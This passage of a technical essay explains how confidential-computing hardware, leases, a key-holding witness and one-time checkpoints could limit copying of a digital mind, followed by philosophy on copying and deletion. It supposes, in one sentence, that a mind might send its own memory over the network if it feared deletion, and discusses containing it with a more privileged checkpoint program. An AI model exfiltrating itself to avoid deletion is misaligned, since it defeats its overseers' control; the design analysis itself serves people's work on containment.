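Confidential virtual machines have a better clock. In TDX, the trusted module controls the time-stamp counter that a guest reads, and the host can't set the counter back or change its rate once the guest exists. SEV-SNP offers similar protection through an optional feature called Secure TSC, so an inspector would have to require that feature. Both counters keep running while the host pauses the guest, so a guest that checks the time after a pause can detect that its lease has ended. The counters measure elapsed time, which is all a lease needs, but don't supply a trusted date.

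Even with a good clock, a guest can detect an expired lease only when it checks. The host can pause a guest just after a check, and once resumed, the guest runs until its next one. For a payment program, a check before every outside effect is enough if receivers also reject old permission numbers, since a stale copy then can't spend anything. For a mind, the rule may limit the computation itself. If the mind checked its lease every 10 milliseconds, a resumed copy could think for up to 10 milliseconds alongside its replacement, and the host might repeat this with each new lease.

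A stricter design would check the lease outside the program. The host can't resume a trust domain without going through the TDX module, so the module could refuse to run any program whose lease had ended. The module would also need a timer to stop a program whose lease ended while it was running. Intel's migration protocol has no such rule, but adding one would remove the need to trust the program to stop itself.

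### What a witness cannot do

A witness cannot stop a copy from running outside the sealed hardware. An operator that has used a flaw like CVE-2025-30513 to read the mind's state can remove the lease check and run the mind on an ordinary server, without a key or a vote.

A witness also can't bring back memory that existed only on a dead machine. Suppose the destination crashes an hour after a successful move. All five members of the witness may agree that the mind can run somewhere else, but they hold only votes, keys or counters. If the source still has its frozen copy, they could authorise that copy once the destination's lease has ended, but the mind would lose the hour since the move. If the operator has deleted the source's copy, the mind can return only from a saved checkpoint, and the witness would have to make sure that nobody restored the checkpoint twice.

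## Checkpointing a digital mind

If a machine crashes while a mind is running on it, only a checkpoint can bring the mind back. But a checkpoint is also a dormant duplicate, because anyone who can start a mind from it after a crash can also do so while the original is still running. *The Forking Way* (2024) notes that a host can fork a program by starting it twice from one saved state and supplying different inputs. Doing this to a digital mind would produce two minds with the same memories up to the checkpoint and different ones afterwards.

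Among a million minds, roughly 333,000 crashes would be expected each year, and without checkpoints all of them would be fatal. Hourly checkpoints would limit the loss to about 167,000 hours of experience, or 19 years, across all the minds, and no mind would disappear. That is a strong reason to keep checkpoints and look for a way to stop the operator from using them freely.

### Intel leaves snapshots to the guest

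Intel's migration protocol requires both machines to be running during a move. With a stored snapshot, the source could save the image while the destination is off, and the destination could load it while the source is off. The *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2026), Intel's April draft, lists snapshots as unsupported because they have additional security requirements that it does not cover. The September 2025 edition has the same exclusion. Intel also lists a June 2026 edition, which is worth checking before relying on the exclusion.

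The April draft doesn't explain the extra requirements, but one is probably a way to track how often a stored image is loaded. In a live move, the destination can prove to the source that it has abandoned the transfer. A stored image may have no destination yet, and the source may no longer exist when somebody loads it, so neither module can keep count.

The draft suggests that a trust domain "could un-hibernate the image itself", much as a laptop saves its memory to disk and reads it back later. A simple version is already common. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot live migration* advises customers to save their work to a storage bucket or a second disk and continue after the confidential virtual machine restarts.

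For a mind, self-made snapshots would bypass the start token completely:

1. The mind's own software encrypts its memory and writes it to disk. The TDX module treats this as ordinary output, and the mind stays in the RUNNABLE state.
2. The host builds a new trust domain with the same startup software.
3. That software reads the saved image, decrypts it and continues from there.
4. The host repeats steps 2 and 3 on another machine.

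Each trust domain is new to its module, and no migration session takes place in which a module could request a token. Intel's guarantee still holds, but it covers only migrations. Not marking the mind as migratable wouldn't help either, because the mark controls only the module's own export functions.

Attestation is more useful here. The hardware measures the startup software, so an inspector can read that software and accept only a version that must get its key from a witness.

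### A checkpoint that opens once

Nakatsuka and colleagues built CTR, the closest existing system. In CTR, the source stops before its saved state leaves the enclave, and a key service then releases the key to one destination. A checkpointed mind, by contrast, keeps running after the save. When somebody wants to restore the checkpoint, possibly months later, the witness therefore has to check that the old instance has stopped.

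The following design combines CTR's key service with version numbers and leases. For each mind, the witness records the latest checkpoint's number and key, and which instance has the lease.

To save the mind:

1. A checkpoint program pauses the mind, gives the saved state the next number, say 58, and encrypts it with a new random key.
2. It writes the file to disk and reads it back to check it. The operator can make as many copies of the file as it likes.
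3. It sends the key, the number and a hash of the file to the witness, then erases its own copy of the key.
4. The witness checks that the sender has the current lease, records version 58 and deletes the key to version 57. The mind continues.

To restore it:

1. A new trust domain proves by attestation that it runs the approved restore program, and requests version 58.
2. The witness checks that 58 is the newest version and that the old instance has stopped. It accepts either a signed message that the instance has shut down for good or the end of the instance's lease.
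3. The witness sends the key in a form that only this trust domain can read. The restore program loads the mind but keeps it paused.
4. The restore program saves the mind again as version 59, with a new key. The witness records version 59, deletes the key to 58 and grants a lease.
5. The mind continues.

If the witness deleted the key to version 58 right after sending it, a crash one second later would destroy the mind. Saving version 59 before deleting the key avoids this. If the new machine fails before it gets a lease, the mind has not run there, so the witness can cancel that machine's claim and send the key to another machine.

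The version number stops the operator from restoring an old checkpoint. As with SGX counters, though, two machines could both present the newest checkpoint, so the lease is needed to stop the second machine.

An old checkpoint also contains old software. Wilde and colleagues describe attacks in which someone reinstalls an outdated program with known flaws to reach the data sealed under it. Restoring a checkpoint of a whole virtual machine would also bring back its old operating system, including any flaws the operator has since patched. The restore program should therefore install security updates before the mind resumes.

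The witness needs protection as well, because anyone with both the key and the file could decrypt the mind. Splitting the key among five members, so that any three can rebuild it, would stop a single dishonest member from doing this.

The mind's own software could also leak a copy. TDX keeps the host from reading the mind's memory, but it doesn't stop the mind from sending that memory over the network, which it might want to do if it feared deletion. To prevent this, the checkpoint program would have to run with more privileges than the mind and control its network and disks. TDX partitioning might provide that separation by putting the program and the mind in different virtual machines.

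Even if all of this works, the operator can repeat a mind's experience. Versions 58 and 59 contain the same state, so the operator could run the restored mind on a task for 50 minutes, cut the power, restore version 59 and try again. Only one mind would run at any moment, but the operator would get many attempts from the same starting point. A protocol can't prevent this and also let the mind recover from a real crash in its first hour, because the witness can't distinguish a deliberate power cut from a crash.

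The witness can at least count the restores. If a machine crashes once every three years on average, it would crash three or more times in a year only about once in 200 years. The witness could approve two crash restores a year automatically and require an investigation before approving any more.

### Three ways to restore the same mind

Suppose the mind has 1 TB of memory and saves a checkpoint every hour, on the hour. Saving or loading a checkpoint over a 100 Gb/s network takes 80 seconds. The lease lasts about a minute.

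| | Planned shutdown at 14:20 | Crash at 14:47 | Network failure at 14:47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the witness knows the old instance has stopped | Signed message | The lease has ended | The lease has ended |
| Newest checkpoint | 14:20 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Experience lost | None | 47 minutes | About 48 minutes, or none if the operator waits |
| Time the mind is paused or absent | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes, or until the network returns |

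In the planned shutdown, the mind's software saves a final checkpoint and commits to never resuming on that machine. The mind is paused while the checkpoint is saved, loaded and saved again under the new number.

The witness receives no message after the crash, so it waits for the lease to end and then releases the 14:00 checkpoint. The mind resumes with no memory of the last 47 minutes.

The network failure looks the same to the witness, but the mind is still running on the old machine. It can't renew its lease, so it pauses at about 14:48. An honest operator can usually find out what happened by looking at the machine. If the operator waits and the network returns at 15:30, the mind gets a new lease and continues with all its memories.

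If the operator restores the 14:00 checkpoint instead, the old machine still holds a paused mind that remembers those 48 minutes. The witness does not renew the old machine's lease while the restored mind is running. By 15:30, the restored mind has about 40 minutes of experience that the paused one lacks. There is no established way to merge the two, so deleting either one loses some experience. After a network failure, waiting is therefore better unless the mind is needed urgently.

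### How often to save

A crash is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints. If checkpoints are a time T apart, a crash erases up to T of experience, and T/2 on average. With hourly checkpoints, the average loss is half an hour.

Saving more often reduces the loss from a crash but increases the time the mind spends paused. The table assumes an 80-second pause per save and one crash every three years.

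| Interval | Average loss per crash | Average loss per year | Time paused per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 49 days |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 8.1 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 4 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 34 hours | 17 hours | 5.7 hours | 5.7 hours |

Let C be the length of the pause and F the average time between crashes. The mind spends a share C/T of its time paused and loses a share T/(2F) to crashes. If forgetting a minute is w times as bad as being paused for a minute, the total cost is lowest when

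T = √(2CF/w)

With C = 80 seconds, F = 94.7 million seconds and w = 1, the best interval is about 34 hours. Hourly checkpoints are best only if w is about 1,200, meaning that forgetting a minute is about 1,200 times as bad as pausing for one. That may be reasonable, since a pause only delays experience while a crash erases it. The checkpoint program could save only the memory that has changed, so that frequent checkpoints would lose less time to pauses.

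### State outside the protected memory

A memory image is useful only if the rest of the mind's state matches it. Suppose a mind is checkpointed at 14:00 and changes a file at 14:30, and then the machine crashes. The restored mind remembers the file as it was at 14:00 and may overwrite the newer work. Each checkpoint therefore needs a matching snapshot of the disks, with the snapshot's hash stored inside the encrypted image so that the host can't substitute a different snapshot.

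A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a digital mind is a language model whose weights don't change while it runs, the operator needs to save them only once. The mind's individual history is in the rest of its state, such as the cache of intermediate results from the text it has already processed. An operator with an unprotected copy of the weights can start a new instance without a checkpoint. The new instance would lack the original's memories, so whether it counts as a duplicate depends on how the rule against duplicates defines one. In an emulated brain, learning changes the connections between neurons, so every checkpoint has to include them.

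Restoring a checkpoint can't take back messages that the mind has already sent. The restored mind won't remember a promise it made after the checkpoint, even though the other person does, and it might repeat a payment. The system could hold back each message until a checkpoint includes it, as Fernando and colleagues' V-Recover does, but with hourly checkpoints a reply could take an hour. It would be more practical to keep a protected log of sent messages, which the restored mind could read to learn what it had said.

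### Getting the state out of a confidential GPU

Much of a mind's state might be in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a TDX machine with a confidential GPU protects weights, intermediate results, prompts and generated text, including on the links between processors. This protection also makes the state harder to save.

In ordinary mode, the functions in NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* can bring a program's GPU memory into the host's memory. NVIDIA requires that it be restored on a GPU of the same chip type with enough memory. That could be a problem for a mind meant to last for decades, because its checkpoints couldn't be restored once the last suitable chip wore out.

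Some older tools instead record a program's commands to the GPU and replay them. *CRIUgpu* (2025) warns that replaying can be slow and can leave the GPU in an inconsistent state, partly because floating-point calculations don't always give the same results. A mind rebuilt this way might differ from the one that crashed.

NVIDIA's checkpoint functions don't work in confidential mode. In the forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a user who tried them got the error "operation not supported". A reply confirms that live migration doesn't work either, but says it is under investigation. The reply also warns that a malicious owner could move the data to their own machine.

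Cloud companies have the same limit. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists live migration as unsupported for confidential machines with H100 GPUs, and Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* did the same in mid-2025. Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* reports that Microsoft has since introduced live migration for confidential virtual machines on Azure, but it is unclear whether this includes machines with GPUs.

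The mind's own software can still save the GPU's contents. NVIDIA (2025) lists ordinary copies from GPU memory to the virtual machine as supported in confidential mode, although copies of CUDA arrays, which use a special memory layout, fail. The software would have to stop its calculations, copy out everything it needs and add it to the encrypted checkpoint. Microsoft's machine has 94 GB of GPU memory and 320 GiB of main memory, so saving all of it over its 40 Gb/s network would take about a minute and a half.

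The software has to finish saving the mind's state before the GPU's driver shuts down, because shutting down destroys the session keys. The GPU won't start a new session until a reset has erased its memory. This prevents a leftover copy in the GPU, but any unsaved data is lost. With TDX Connect, the restored mind's software also has to check the new GPU's identity and configuration before trusting it, as Intel (2025) specifies.

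In 2026, a confidential GPU cannot export a mind by itself, but a mind's software can save its own GPU state if it is written to do so. An inspector has to examine that software, because neither the GPU nor the TDX module limits how many times somebody can restore the saved state.

### What a cap should count

A rule that allows "one copy" of a mind could limit the number running, the number that somebody could start, or both. These numbers can differ widely:

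| Situation | Running | Operator could start alone | Could start with the witness's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind has no checkpoint | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The witness holds the checkpoint's key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The operator holds the checkpoint's key | 1 | No limit | 0 |
| The operator restored the mind after a network failure, and the old machine still holds a paused copy | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A limit on running instances would treat all four situations alike, even though the operator in the third could start a thousand minds as soon as the inspector left. A limit on everything restorable would rule out the third, but it would also ban the checkpoint in the second, which protects the mind from being lost in a crash.

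The best limit depends on the purpose of the rule. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss how minds that are easy to copy could undermine elections in which each mind has one vote. To protect such elections, it is not enough to count the minds running on an ordinary day, because somebody could restore thousands just before the vote. If the rule is meant to prevent suffering, a dormant file matters less than a mind that is made to live through the same hour a hundred times. A limit on running instances would not catch that abuse either, but the witness's record of restores would reveal it.

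A sensible rule for the digital mind in this example would allow one running instance, a backup whose key the witness holds, and a limited number of restores. It would forbid copies that the operator could start alone. An inspector should count the places that hold a key and check when each one may release it, rather than count files, because the operator gains nothing by copying an encrypted file.

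### What copying and deletion might mean to the mind

Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AI systems later, ideally including the full state of each instance when it ends. Future people could then revive a system if they concluded that it had deserved better treatment. Keeping such an archive conflicts with a rule that a move must leave nothing behind, unless the archive is locked in the same way as a backup. Deleting the last key would then be much more serious than pausing the mind, since a paused mind can still continue.

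Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of emulated human brains, which he calls ems. They often create short-lived copies, called spurs, to do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Hanson expects many ems to see the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon, because another copy with nearly all the same memories continues. On that view, losing 47 minutes in a crash is unpleasant but isn't a death.

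Hanson is predicting what ems would accept, and their acceptance would be weak evidence that ending a spur is harmless, because employers would choose to copy the ems who minded least. The spur might also view its ending differently from the copy that survives it, especially if it had learned or decided something it cared about.

Philosophers disagree about whether destroying the source after a transfer harms anyone. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention. These would all continue if a machine destroyed someone's body and rebuilt it elsewhere, so he thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival. If Parfit is right, a mind loses nothing important when a server freezes it, sends its complete state to another server and deletes the original.

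David Chalmers sets out the opposing argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It starts with a transfer that leaves the source running. Most people would then call the source the original and the new mind a copy. Deleting the source doesn't change the copy, so it can't turn the copy into the original. On this view, the move creates a new mind and kills the old one, though a perfect handover makes this harder to notice.

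Chalmers was discussing the transfer of a human brain to a computer, and the argument seems weaker for a mind that is already a program. An operating system regularly moves a program between processor cores and to different parts of memory. If a change of hardware ended the mind, the mind might end many times a day without leaving its server. A defender could reply that those changes happen within one continuous process, whereas restoring from a checkpoint starts a new one.

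The order of events matters on Parfit's view too. If the source stops before sending its final state, the new copy has all its memories, and deleting the source loses nothing. But if the source has run for another 48 minutes, as in the network failure, deleting it erases memories that exist nowhere else. An operator who accepts Parfit's view therefore still has a reason to wait for the network to return. An operator who rejects it has a reason to avoid the transfer altogether.

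The mind may have its own opinion about being restored from a checkpoint, and the operator could ask for it before a crash. One mind might accept any restore that loses less than a day. Another might prefer a long pause to the deletion of a version of itself that remembers more. The witness could store these instructions with the key and apply them when the mind can't answer.
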